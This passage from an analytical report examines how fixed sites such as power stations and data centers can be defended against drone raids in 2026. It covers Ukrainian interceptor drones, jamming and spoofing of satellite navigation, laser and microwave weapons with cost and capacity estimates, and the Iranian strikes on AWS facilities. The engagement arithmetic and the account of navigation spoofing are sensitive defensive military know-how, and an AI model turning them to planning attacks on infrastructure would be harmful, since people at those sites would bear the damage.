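| 600 km/h (fastest jet drone) | never | 1.8 km | 1.9 seconds |

A pilot who misses a propeller drone head-on may have time to turn the interceptor around and chase it, but the interceptor can't catch a jet drone that has got past it. The crew could launch a second interceptor, but if that took another minute, a jet drone flying at 400 km/h would reach the site first.

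Interceptor drones face other problems besides speed. Some Shaheds now carry a rear-facing camera and swerve when an interceptor approaches, and others fly as low as 100 m to avoid radar. Bad weather hampers every type of interceptor drone.

### Results up to the summer of 2026

Interceptor drones brought down 30 percent of the Russian drones that Ukraine destroyed in February 2026, according to *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026). Around Kyiv, where coverage is better, they brought down more than 70 percent of the Shaheds destroyed that month (Ukrinform, *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv*).

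In May, then defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that interceptors' share of Shahed kills nationwide had doubled in four months (Ukrinform, *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*). *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May, but Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s small air defense network downs 3,500 drones in May* gives that figure for May alone. Russia launched nearly 7,500 long-range drones that month, but the 3,500 include other types, such as reconnaissance drones, so dividing 3,500 by 7,500 would overstate the interceptors' share.

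Ukraine stopped about 95 percent of Shahed-type drones at the peak in May, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*.

#### Success per flight

Ukrainian crews flew 6,300 interceptor drone sorties in February and brought down more than 1,500 drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%*. That is about one kill for every four flights. Zelensky has put the average success rate at over 60 percent, and Arab News cites reports of over 85 percent for the Sting interceptor.

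These figures probably measure different things. A sortie can end without the pilot finding a target, and a success rate may count only interceptors that reached one. One Ukrainian unit flew the same fixed-wing interceptor 50 times without finding anything to attack, and landed it safely each time. The lower figure is more useful for estimating how many crews a country needs, while the higher is closer to the kill probability used earlier.

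#### Production and crews

In January, Zelensky said that Ukraine was making around 1,000 interceptor drones a day, while UNITED24 Media put the figure at 1,500. That would be 30,000 to 45,000 a month, or roughly five to seven for every sortie flown in February. The military received twice as many interceptor drones in the first four months of 2026 as in all of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine doubled all of 2025’s interceptor drones in just four months* (2026).

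Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, who commands the air force's unmanned air defenses, said in February that staffing was the biggest challenge for interceptor drones and that production was not a problem. Patriot crews, by contrast, are waiting for missiles.

### The cost of each kill

Unmanned Aerial's *The Economics of Shooting Down a Drone With Another Drone* notes that published costs per interception often leave out the hit rate. The costs in the table account for it, using Ukraine's range of 24 to 60 percent for both interceptor drones, although Merops may do better or worse. The assumed hit rates are 50 percent per burst for guns and 80 percent for rockets. The costs cover only ammunition, plus flight time for rockets.

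| Weapon | Reach | Cost of one shot | Cost per kill | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-directed gun | 2–4 km | about $15,000 per burst | about $30,000 | Fast drones, several arriving at once |
| Laser-guided rocket | a few km from the aircraft | $25,000–40,000 | about $50,000–100,000 with flight time | Cloud, supply, few aircraft on patrol |
| Sting | roughly 10–25 km | $2,000–2,500 | $3,300–10,400 | Jet drones, weather, trained crews |
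| Merops | short, like other small interceptors | $10,000–15,000 | $17,000–63,000 | Jet drones, weather, trained crews |

At these prices, a Sting kill costs much less than the $35,000 that CSIS estimates for a Shahed, even at the lower success rate. If Iran can build a Shahed for $7,000, the defender might still spend more than the attacker, but the difference would be a few thousand dollars instead of several million. Reusing interceptors that find no target would lower the cost further.

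### Jet drones in the autumn

Russia responded to the interceptors with faster drones. Harasym and colleagues report that Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June and 1,500 in July. The Institute for the Study of War (2026), a Washington research group, cites a Ukrainian count of more than 2,800 in August.

| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Share stopped | Jet drones not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
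| August | over 2,800 | about 52% | about 1,340 |
| September, most of the month | 2,730 | 55% | about 1,230 |
| October | about 4,070 | 66% | about 1,380 |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 77% | 255, or about 1,100 a month |

The August rate is the number of interceptions (1,460, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s air defense intercepted more than 4,600 aerial targets in August*) divided by the number launched. *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Zelensky gave the September figures before the month ended.

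The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* gives October interception rates of 66 percent for jet-powered Shaheds and 89 percent for ordinary ones. Dividing the 2,688 jet interceptions listed in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) by the 66 percent rate gives the number of jet-powered Shaheds launched. The November figures come from h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026).

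Ukraine's interception rate for jet drones rose by half between August and late November, but roughly as many got through each month because Russia launched more. In one week in late November, 255 jet drones got through, compared with roughly 70 drones of other types (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia’s jet Shaheds in a week*).

On 6 December, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that his forces could stop at least 80 percent of jet-powered drones and 95 to 100 percent of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather. Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, also quotes him calling the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation". At his rates, Ukraine should have stopped about 60 drones on the night of 4 December, but it stopped 44. One night doesn't disprove his average, but it shows that a site's defenses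 can do much worse than average on a given night.

The improvement isn't due to cheap interceptors alone. Drapatyi said F-16 fighters bring down 40 percent of the jet drones, and that Ukraine is short of air-to-air missiles for the fighters. Ukraine's monthly totals for the autumn list the types of drone destroyed but not the weapons that destroyed them, so they don't show how much the new interceptors contributed.

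Faster interceptors are still being introduced. The jet-powered Alexa Spatium entered service on 21 August, and the Sting S, a faster version of the Sting, was moving toward mass production in September after its first kills. An engineer on one program told the Kyiv Independent that faster prototypes cost little more than existing interceptors, while Russia pays significantly more for a jet drone than for a propeller one. Zelensky says Russia nevertheless plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027.

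Independent analyses of this trend mostly rely on the Ukrainian air force's own counts.

### Ukrainian help in the Gulf

Iran's attacks gave the Gulf states and the United States an urgent reason to use Ukraine's experience. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukrainian interceptors and specialists helped strengthen the defenses of American bases in the region. Amoah and colleagues write that Ukrainian military advisers there were "astonished" to see coalition forces "firing thoughtlessly". Amoah and colleagues mention eight Patriot missiles fired at one drone. At $4 million each, those missiles would cost $32 million, enough to buy almost 14,000 Stings.

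Neither account gives the number of Iranian drones that Ukrainian crews or interceptors brought down, so it is hard to judge how much they helped. Ukrainian officials said in April that Gulf countries wanted to buy interceptor drones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But in March, Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had denied reports that it was negotiating with Ukrainian firms.

Gulf states would also need trained crews and suitable radars. Arman Mahmoudian, a researcher at the University of South Florida, told Arab News that using these methods takes training and battlefield experience, and that Ukraine itself had not fully overcome Russia's drones.

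### What this means for a fixed site

Watling points out that Ukraine can use short-range interceptors because Shaheds often cross hundreds of kilometers of its territory, so crews along the way can shoot down part of each raid before it reaches its target. Drones attacking a small country, or a site near a border or coast, may not have to fly that far over defended territory. The attacker can also go around interceptors that are all in one place, and covering every approach takes thousands of them.

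Each site that can't rely on crews farther out therefore needs its own crews. A power station that kept two four-person interceptor crews on duty at all times would need about 40 people, allowing for shifts and leave. At $50,000 each, they would cost $2 million a year. Protecting 100 such sites would take 4,000 people and $200 million a year, before buying any radars or drones. If one site's crews shot down five drones in a year, their pay alone would come to $400,000 per kill, far more than the price of a Sting.

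Two crews would still be easy to overwhelm. Under the assumptions in the speed table, each crew would have time for about two attempts against propeller drones arriving together. At a 60 percent success rate, the four interceptors would destroy two or three drones. Against jets, each crew would have time for one attempt.

Radio interference limits how many crews can defend one site. Bower and Martire found that about six to eight interceptors can operate in one area before their signals seriously interfere with each other, although equipment on other frequencies could raise that number. Eight crews firing 16 interceptors would destroy about 10 propeller drones. Those crews would require 160 staff and $8 million a year in pay. A site facing 50 drones would need help from crews farther out, with its own guns as a last line of defense.

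Ukraine is already asking companies to help with air defense. Nearly 100 had joined its private air defense program by mid-October, and their crews had shot down more than 60 targets in under a year (Mukhina, 2026, *To scale up air defense without straining the front, Ukraine enlists business*). The crews use interceptor drones and automated turrets under air force command. Companies that have shot down Shahed drones include Nova Poshta, Ukraine's largest delivery company (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine’s Delivery Giant Built Its Own Air Defense*).

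Sixty targets is fewer than one per company. By August, the program's crews had gone on duty almost 400 times and made just over 50 kills, or about one kill for every eight shifts, according to Ракурс's *Частная ПВО уже сбила более 50 воздушных целей*. The program may still be worthwhile, since one Shahed can do millions of dollars of damage, but most of the money pays for crews to wait on duty.

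These weapons also leave a site exposed to ballistic missiles, which fall too fast for an interceptor drone or a pilot guiding rockets with a laser to engage. A gun might hit one in its last second or two, but the wreckage and perhaps an intact warhead would still land on the site. Watling writes that Russia's cruise and ballistic missiles, rather than its Shaheds, reliably get through and do the heavy damage. In October, Ukraine intercepted more than 7,000 attack drones and decoys but only 11 Iskander-M and KN-23 ballistic missiles.

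## Jamming, lasers and microwave weapons

Guns and interceptor drones engage one target at a time, so a large enough raid can overwhelm them. Jammers, lasers and microwave weapons use electricity instead of ammunition, so they are very cheap to fire. But a site facing 50 drones at once benefits more from a weapon that lets it stop more drones at once than from one that only lowers the cost of each kill.

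### How a drone finds its way

Before launching a Shahed, the crew enters the target's coordinates. In flight, a receiver works out the drone's position by timing signals from navigation satellites, such as those of the American GPS and Russian GLONASS systems. Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, track the drone's movement between satellite readings and take over if the signal disappears. Their small errors add up, so without satellites the estimate of the drone's position gets steadily worse. Some drones also carry a camera and a radio link, which let a distant operator change the drone's course.

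Satellite navigation signals travel about 20,000 km and arrive very weak, so a transmitter on the ground can easily drown them out. Jamming does this with radio noise, which prevents the receiver from working out its position. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. Suppose a drone is flying toward a power station, and a spoofer makes its receiver report a position 5 km east of the true one. The autopilot steers west to correct the apparent error, and the drone comes down 5 km west of the station.

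Pokrova, Ukraine's best-known system of this kind, relies mainly on spoofing over large areas. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defense research group, describes an attack on 5 September 2024 in which some drones lost their position and others left Ukrainian airspace for Russia or Belarus.

### How many drones Ukraine loses track of

For a time, Ukraine's air force reported drones it had shot down separately from "lost" drones, which vanished from tracking without reaching a target. The figures for 2 October 2024 come from Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*, and those for February 2025 come from two later Ukrinform reports, *Ukrainian forces down 138 Russian drones, 119 disappear from radar* and *Ukrainian forces shoot down 110 Russian drones, another 66 disappear from radar*.

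| Attack | Launched | Shot down | "Lost" | Share "lost" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | 105 | 78 | 23 | 22% |
| 22–23 February 2025 | 267 | 138 | 119 | 45% |
| 25–26 February 2025 | 177 | 110 | 66 | 37% |

The Institute for the Study of War credited electronic warfare with the increase in late 2024. Odessa Journal quotes Skoretskyi, a Ukrainian involved in the work, as saying that electronic warfare neutralizes more than 50 percent of Russian aerial targets.

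Decoys make these numbers hard to interpret. The air force described all 66 drones lost on 26 February as decoys. Many decoys carry no warhead and may simply fly until they crash. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026), a study for the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, estimates that about 41 percent of the drones Russia launched in 2025 were decoys. At that rate, the raid of 22–23 February included about 109 decoys, so nearly all of the 119 lost drones could have been decoys that crashed without being jammed.

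Recent figures, including the air force's count for 4 December 2026, don't separate drones that were jammed from drones that were shot down. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's "small" air defence downs over 2,100 Russian assets in one month* (2026) reports that in April Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, said one branch of the forces was shooting down or jamming more than half of Russia's drones. In Anokhin's monthly table, hits and interceptions always add up to the number of launches, so a drone that ran out of fuel over a forest counts as an interception.

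Hits are easier to verify than losses, and they suggest that jamming became less effective during 2025. Anokhin finds that 2 to 3 percent of the drones launched in January and February hit something, compared with 17 percent in December. The reasons Anokhin gives are cameras, modems, better antennas and more attacks on places near the border, but the data can't show how much each contributed.

### How Russia has responded

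An ordinary receiver has one antenna, which picks up signals from every direction. A multi-element antenna compares the signals reaching each element and cancels those from directions where it detects a jammer. In principle, an antenna with 8 elements can cancel up to 7 jammers in different directions, and one with 16 can cancel up to 15. Russia moved from 8 elements to 16 in 2024 and 2025, according to the Snake Island Institute. Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, says in Ukrinform's *Russia upgrades Shahed drones with new tech, EW protection* that suppressing one Shahed now takes more jamming stations than before, though he still considers jamming effective.

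Other changes reduce the drone's dependence on satellite navigation. Software can estimate a position by comparing the camera's view with stored images of the ground, although darkness and cloud make this harder. An operator watching the video can also steer by eye, if the link holds. Russia has tried several kinds of link:

- Mobile networks. Ukrainian intelligence described a Shahed with a camera and mobile-phone modems in August 2025. Switching off the network would stop the link but cut off everyone else in the area too.
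- Starlink satellite terminals. SpaceX blocked unauthorized terminals on 1 February 2026 at Ukraine's request. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that this was already hurting Russia's long-range attacks on supply routes.
- Mesh networks, in which drones relay signals to each other. Russia has also placed relay stations in Belarus.

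Some smaller drones avoid radio by unspooling a fiber-optic cable that carries video and commands. The cable's length limits their range, so they threaten a site near a front line, or one that an attacker can approach on the ground, much more than a site hundreds of kilometers away.

Russia has also begun to use jamming against the defenders. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* (2026) reports that some Shaheds now carry transmitters meant to disrupt the interceptor drones chasing them. A Ukrainian official played down the change, and an American analyst called the early results mixed. A defender's own jammers can also disrupt its interceptors if both use the same frequencies.

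### Why a large site is hard to protect by jamming

A drone doesn't need much precision to hit a large site at a known position. Suppose a site measures 500 m by 500 m, and a jammed drone's estimate of its speed is typically wrong by 1 m per second in each direction. The table shows how far off course the drone would typically be on arrival, and the chance that it would still land inside the fence.

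| Distance from the site when jamming begins | Propeller drone (180 km/h) | Jet drone (400 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 400 m off, 22% land inside | 180 m off, 70% land inside |
| 50 km | 1,000 m off, 4% | 450 m off, 18% |
| 100 km | 2,000 m off, 1% | 900 m off, 5% |

A jet drone spends less time without satellite navigation, so it drifts less. Jamming would protect a single 50 m building much better, because with the same 180 m error only about 1 percent of the drones would land on it. On a large site, many of the drones that land inside the fence may hit a road or a parking lot, but some will hit something valuable.

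The table also shows why a jammer at the site is a poor substitute for a national network. A transmitter on a 20 m mast has the same 48 km horizon against a low drone as a radar does, and a good antenna on the drone shortens the jammer's reach further. A chain of stations can start to push the drone off course hundreds of kilometers earlier. Spoofing can also work better than jamming, because it steers the drone away instead of leaving it to drift.

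When jamming works, a site can handle more drones, because one transmitter affects every receiver within its reach. In the earlier example, a battery with time for 40 engagements faced 50 weapons, and an average of 11.6 got through. If jamming diverted 10 of the 50 early enough for the crew to ignore them, the average would fall to 1.6. But the crew has to recognize which drones are no longer a threat, or it will waste engagements on them.

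A new antenna can make a jammer useless against every drone fitted with it, so a site that has relied on jamming to divert a fifth of each raid may suddenly face the whole raid. Jamming also does little against ballistic missiles, which can fly most of their short course on inertial sensors.

### Interference with phones and airliners

A jammer can't easily block a drone's satellite navigation without disrupting it for everyone nearby. Phones in Ukraine sometimes show the wrong location during air raid alerts, which the Snake Island Institute takes as a sign of large-scale spoofing. Mobile networks, power grids and data centers also use navigation satellites' signals to synchronize their clocks, so a site that jams those signals needs another accurate source of time.

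Airliners can navigate without satellites, using inertial sensors and radio beacons, but interference gives crews more work and can trigger false terrain warnings. Smaller airports may have no suitable beacon. In April 2024 Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, in Estonia, for a month after GPS interference kept two of its planes from landing. A government at war may accept such disruption, but a site that jammed continuously in peacetime would cause it every day, even if no attack ever came. Most countries restrict jamming by private companies.

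### How a laser destroys a drone

A laser weapon heats one spot on a drone until its structure fails or the components behind it burn out. The time this takes is called the dwell time. Israel's Iron Beam, the best-documented system, has a 100-kilowatt beam and needs several seconds per target, according to Globes' *What happened to Iron Beam?*.

Dwell time increases with distance because the beam spreads. At twice the distance, the spot covers about four times the area, so heating it takes about four times as long. Weather can matter even more. If clear air lets 90 percent of the beam through per kilometer, 59 percent reaches a target 5 km away. If haze cuts that to 50 percent, only 3 percent arrives, and heating the target takes about 19 times as long.

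Waste heat also limits laser weapons. Yehoshua Kalisky, a researcher at Israel's INSS, told Globes that only 30 percent of the energy leaves as laser light. A 100-kilowatt laser therefore draws about 333 kilowatts and produces about 233 kilowatts of waste heat, roughly as much as 115 household heaters.

#### Kills per minute

A laser can deal with only one target at a time:

kills per minute = 60 ÷ (dwell time + time to switch targets), with both times in seconds.

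If one laser beam needs a dwell time of 5 seconds per drone, plus 2 seconds to confirm the kill and aim at the next, it destroys between eight and nine drones a minute. The number it can destroy in a raid depends on how long the drones are within reach. The table assumes that the drones arrive together and fly straight at the laser, and that the beam always destroys its target. It also uses the same dwell time at every distance, which overstates the results for longer ranges.

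| Reach of the laser | Propeller drones, 5 s dwell | Jet drones, 5 s dwell | Propeller drones, 10 s dwell | Jet drones, 10 s dwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 km | 14 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 10 km | 28 | 12 | 16 | 7 |

A laser working alongside the battery raises the number of weapons a site can handle. In our example, a 5 km laser in clear weather would shoot down 14 of the 50 drones before the battery had to engage them. Expected leakers would fall from 11.6 to 1.4 against propeller drones, or to 5.6 against jets. In fog, the laser might contribute nothing, and expected leakers would return to 11.6.

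More powerful beams would only partly solve the problem of engaging drones one by one, though Kalisky expects them to solve it. Raising a laser's power from 100 to 500 kilowatts might cut the dwell time from 5 seconds to 1, but switching targets would still take 2 seconds. The rate would therefore rise only from about 8.6 kills a minute to 20, while the weapon would have to get rid of five times as much heat.

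### Iron Beam in service

Israel first used lasers in combat in October 2024, when various versions of Iron Beam shot down around 40 Hezbollah drones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system*. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD and Rafael Deliver First Operational High-Power Laser System* (2025) announced the delivery of the first operational Iron Beam on 28 December 2025. The ministry's director-general said the technology had reached "full operational maturity".

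The Iran war began two months later, but Israel hardly used Iron Beam in it. Early March footage in Ynet's *Video appears to show first combat use of Israel’s Iron Beam* seemed to show the laser shooting down a Hezbollah drone, but nobody confirmed this. About a week later, CTech's *Iron Beam remains unused despite renewed drone threat from Iran and Lebanon* reported that the military had not activated the laser, and on 12 March the military acknowledged that it was not using it regularly. Globes describes drones circling over northern Israel until soldiers shot them down from helicopters or with assault rifles.

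On 1 May the air force explained that it would need 14 batteries for the laser to make a significant difference. That can't be the whole explanation, because the only system the military had received was not yet operational, as Zomer (2026) reported in August in *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline*. Officials at Rafael, its manufacturer, said the system still needed adjustments, although the company's chairman had earlier predicted that the process would take only days.

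Israel is still pursuing the weapon. In July, *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam, pairing missiles with laser pulses* (Greenberg, 2026) described a test that combined the two systems against swarms. By November, The Jerusalem Post's sources said production was progressing well and expected lasers to play a larger role by the end of the year. That forecast deserves some doubt, because announcements over the previous year had been premature.

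#### What a laser kill costs

Zomer reports an expected price of a few shekels per interception, and Arab News gives about $3.50. Electricity accounts for little of that, since five seconds at 333 kilowatts uses less than half a kilowatt-hour, which costs under 10 cents at ordinary prices.

Globes puts the price of each Iron Beam laser at tens of millions of shekels, and estimates that an effective layer along Israel's northern border would require billions more. If one system cost $10 million, it would have to destroy roughly 1,000 to 3,000 drones to match a Sting interceptor's cost per kill, excluding crews and repairs for both. At the same price, a laser that guards one power station and shoots down 20 drones in its lifetime would cost $500,000 per kill, and electricity would add almost nothing to that.

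Ran Kochav, a former commander of Israel's air and missile defenses, told Globes that a laser could usefully add to the lowest layer of defense, as another Iron Dome launcher would, but that expectations were exaggerated. Iron Beam cannot stop Iran's ballistic missiles, and some of The Jerusalem Post's sources think lasers that can are five to ten years away or more.

### Ukrainian and American lasers

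On 25 November 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises President Zelensky's office, announced that a Ukrainian laser called Blysk had shot down a jet-powered Russian drone near a critical infrastructure site. Cazalet (2026), in *Ukrainian laser weapon achieves first confirmed kill against Russian jet-powered Geran*, identifies the drone from the footage as almost certainly a Geran-4. Beskrestnov called it a world first, which may be true for this type of drone, but Israel had laser kills earlier. Cazalet notes that several other countries have claimed laser kills without releasing footage.

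*Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine* (Cook, 2026) reports that the Blysk laser entered use at the start of November and reaches about 1 km. A drone at 400 km/h crosses that distance in nine seconds, so one Blysk has time to shoot down only one, and must start firing immediately. Protecting a site from ten jet drones arriving together from one direction would take about ten of these lasers on that side. Beskrestnov himself describes the technology as very complex and expensive.

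Arab News reports that the US Navy destroyer *Preble* has shot down several drones with HELIOS, a 60-kilowatt laser. Cook writes that the US military has acknowledged using lasers against drones in the Middle East. Development costs make the prices of American lasers hard to compare. Under a 2018 contract, the Navy paid Lockheed Martin $150 million to design and build two HELIOS test units, or $75 million each.

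In March, while Iranian drones were hitting Gulf bases, the Pentagon set a goal of fielding lasers in large numbers within 36 months (Keller 2026, *The Pentagon wants to field laser weapons at scale within 3 years*). It has scheduled a major demonstration for the summer of 2028 (Keller 2026, *The US military wants to showcase battle-ready laser weapons by 2028*). A Pentagon official said in September that the technology was ready and that the armed services only had to buy it (Aviation Week, *Directed Energy Proven, Ready To Scale, Pentagon Official Says*), but the services' reluctance suggests that they are less sure.

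The spaceport at Cape Canaveral will be one of the first American sites to get laser weapons (Altman, 2026, *Laser Weapons Will Be Deployed At Cape Canaveral Spaceport*). It is well suited to them because it is a single valuable site and the military already controls the airspace around it. Its main drone threat is also likely to be a few small aircraft at a time, which a laser can engage one by one.

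### Microwave weapons

A high-power microwave weapon sends out a pulse of radio energy that creates voltages in a drone's wires and circuits, which can disrupt or burn out its electronics. ASME's *High-Powered Microwaves Knock Drones from the Sky* explains that operators can adjust the effect, from jamming a device to destroying it.

A microwave weapon's beam is wide, so one pulse can disable every drone inside it, but the width also limits its range. A beam ten degrees across is 175 m wide at 1 km and 350 m wide at 2 km, which spreads the same energy over four times the area. Doubling the range therefore takes four times the power. A laser concentrates its energy on a spot a few centimeters wide, so it reaches farther with much less power.

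The best-known microwave weapon is Leonidas, made by the American company Epirus. Epirus (2025) reports that on 26 August 2025 Leonidas disabled all 61 drones flown against it in five scenarios, including 49 with one pulse. According to Overt Defense's *Epirus Leonidas System Disables 49-Drone Swarm in Successful Test* (2025), those 49 were small quadcopters similar to commercial ones, and US Army observers were present.

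The 61-of-61 result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence of reliability than 61 separate successes would be. One pulse brought down 49 of the drones, so the test included at most 13 separate successes. Thirteen successes in a row are still consistent with a weapon that fails about one time in five. When a pulse fails, every drone in the beam may survive.

In December 2025 a smaller version of Leonidas mounted on a pickup truck disabled a drone guided by fiber-optic cable, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Demonstrates Microwave Weapon Defeating Fiber-Optic FPV Drones*. Ordinary jamming can't affect such a drone because it has no radio link, but microwaves can still disable its electronics. They should also work against a Shahed with a 16-element antenna, which would give microwave weapons an advantage over jammers, which are becoming less effective. Militarnyi's *Neutralizes Fiber-Optic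 Drones* notes that Leonidas's maker has not disclosed the truck version's specifications and that analysts think it is meant for close-range protection.

These tests all come from the manufacturer and involved small drones. A Shahed is much larger, and its designers could put metal shielding around its electronics, though this would add weight and expense. No one has published a test against drones of that size, so their resistance to these pulses is unknown.

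In principle, microwave weapons increase the number of drones a site can handle more than lasers do, because they are limited by how many directions they have to cover rather than how many drones arrive. If Leonidas worked as well on Shaheds as on quadcopters, ten drones arriving close together would be no harder to stop than one. Drones arriving from all sides would force it to turn between pulses, and a site might need several of these weapons. The US Army paid $66 million for the first four prototypes, or about $16 million each, including development. The beam also affects friendly and hostile aircraft alike, so crews have to keep their own interceptor drones, and any passing aircraft, out of it.

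Microwave weapons and small lasers also have such a short reach that a drone may still hit the site after they disable its electronics, possibly with its warhead intact. Ignoring air resistance, a jet drone flying at 400 km/h and a height of 500 m takes about 10 seconds to fall and could travel up to 1.1 km in that time, so it may land on the site even if the weapon disables it 1 km away.

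## What drone strikes have done to data centers

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company.

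### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into at least three availability zones. The zones are physically separate but no more than 100 km apart, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). A customer that runs its service in two zones should be able to stay online if one fails.

RUSI identifies the drones as Shaheds and says they struck before sunrise. But according to Capacity's *AWS UAE data centre hit by flying debris amid regional attacks* (2026), AWS reported the first impact at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, which is 4:30 p.m. in the UAE. Someone may have mistaken Pacific time for local time. The number of drones that hit each of the two UAE sites is not publicly known. In Bahrain, a drone strike near a third AWS site damaged it, and RUSI attributes that damage to debris.

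The UAE had Patriot and THAAD batteries, fighter jets and attack helicopters. It is unknown whether any guns or short-range missiles were near the AWS buildings. Chan notes that AWS's own guards, fences, cameras and alarms were there to keep out intruders.

#### From impact to outage

At the first UAE site, objects hit the building and caused sparks and a fire. The fire department shut off the main power supply and the generators to fight the fire, which stopped every computer in the building, including those the fire never reached. AWS later said the strikes had caused structural damage and disrupted its power supply, and that water from firefighting had done further damage in some places. A Shahed's 50 kg warhead is too small to wreck a building of this size, so much of the harm probably came from the fire and the effort to put it out.

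The strikes knocked out two of AWS's three UAE zones and disabled or degraded more than 109 services, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran hits Amazon Web Services building in Bahrain*. In Bahrain, one zone lost power. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and other platforms also went down. GDN Online's *Amazon cloud unit's data centres in Bahrain, UAE damaged in drone strikes* reports that the bank blamed a region-wide IT disruption but did not directly link it to AWS.

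Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that AWS can normally lose a single data center with little effect, because others in the same zone take over its work. Losing several can leave too little capacity. Amazon doesn't usually disclose how many data centers it has, so it is hard to tell why hits on two sites disabled two whole zones.

The design works well when failures are independent. If each zone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given week, the chance that at least two of the three fail in the same week is about 3 in a million. This calculation doesn't apply to an air raid, which can hit two zones on the same day.

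#### What Amazon could not recover

On 3 March, AWS said that recovery in the UAE was progressing. On 15 September, it announced that some of the data stored there and in Bahrain was permanently lost.

The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, says the data loss covered two of the damaged facilities. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) quotes AWS notices that describe a larger loss. According to the notices, AWS could not restore data held only in its Bahrain region, or only in one of the three UAE zones. The Bahrain region alone has three sites (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026).

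AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and on equipment that the whole region shares. All three zones therefore needed repairs in September, although only two had gone down on 1 March. Either the first reports understated the damage or the problems spread later. AWS promised an update on restoring the UAE region "in the coming months" and one on Bahrain in early 2027.

Most customers had already moved to other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. The amount of data lost is not public.

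#### Repeated attacks on Bahrain

Further incidents added to Bahrain's losses after the near miss on 1 March. Free Press Journal describes one later that month, with structural damage and a power failure. Iran struck again on 1 April, and News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) reported a temporary disruption. Markovic writes that a second zone went down in April, which took the whole region offline. The region was still offline in September.

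Bahrain had used most of its Patriot interceptors by late March. That may not have mattered on 1 April if the weapon used that day was a drone, but the type of weapon is unclear.

In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain data center in retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026) attributes the claim to state media. AWS's public status page did not confirm it. A strike in July would not have caused a new outage, because the region had already been down for more than three months, but it could have destroyed equipment that engineers still hoped to recover.

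### Did Iran choose these targets?

RUSI considers it "highly likely" that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose. Iran's strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise, and a Shahed can easily hit a building as large as a data center. After the attacks, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft and other American companies. The Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

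An accident seems unlikely, since drones directly hit two sites belonging to the same company at about the same time. AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026) did note at the time that stray weapons were also hitting Gulf cities. The list and the claim are weak evidence of intent, because both came after the strikes and the Guards had reason to present a lucky hit as planned.

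The 1 April strike was almost certainly deliberate. It came a day after the Guards explicitly threatened American technology companies, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AWS Bahrain facility struck for second time* (2026).

RUSI doubts that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military was using the sites. It suggests other motives, including frightening off investors, disrupting daily life and making the Gulf states use up interceptors.

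If stray drones caused the damage, a data center's risk depends mostly on how much fire passes nearby. If Iran chose the sites, their owners should expect it to attack again, as it did in Bahrain. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables serving them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

### The Pure Data Centre site

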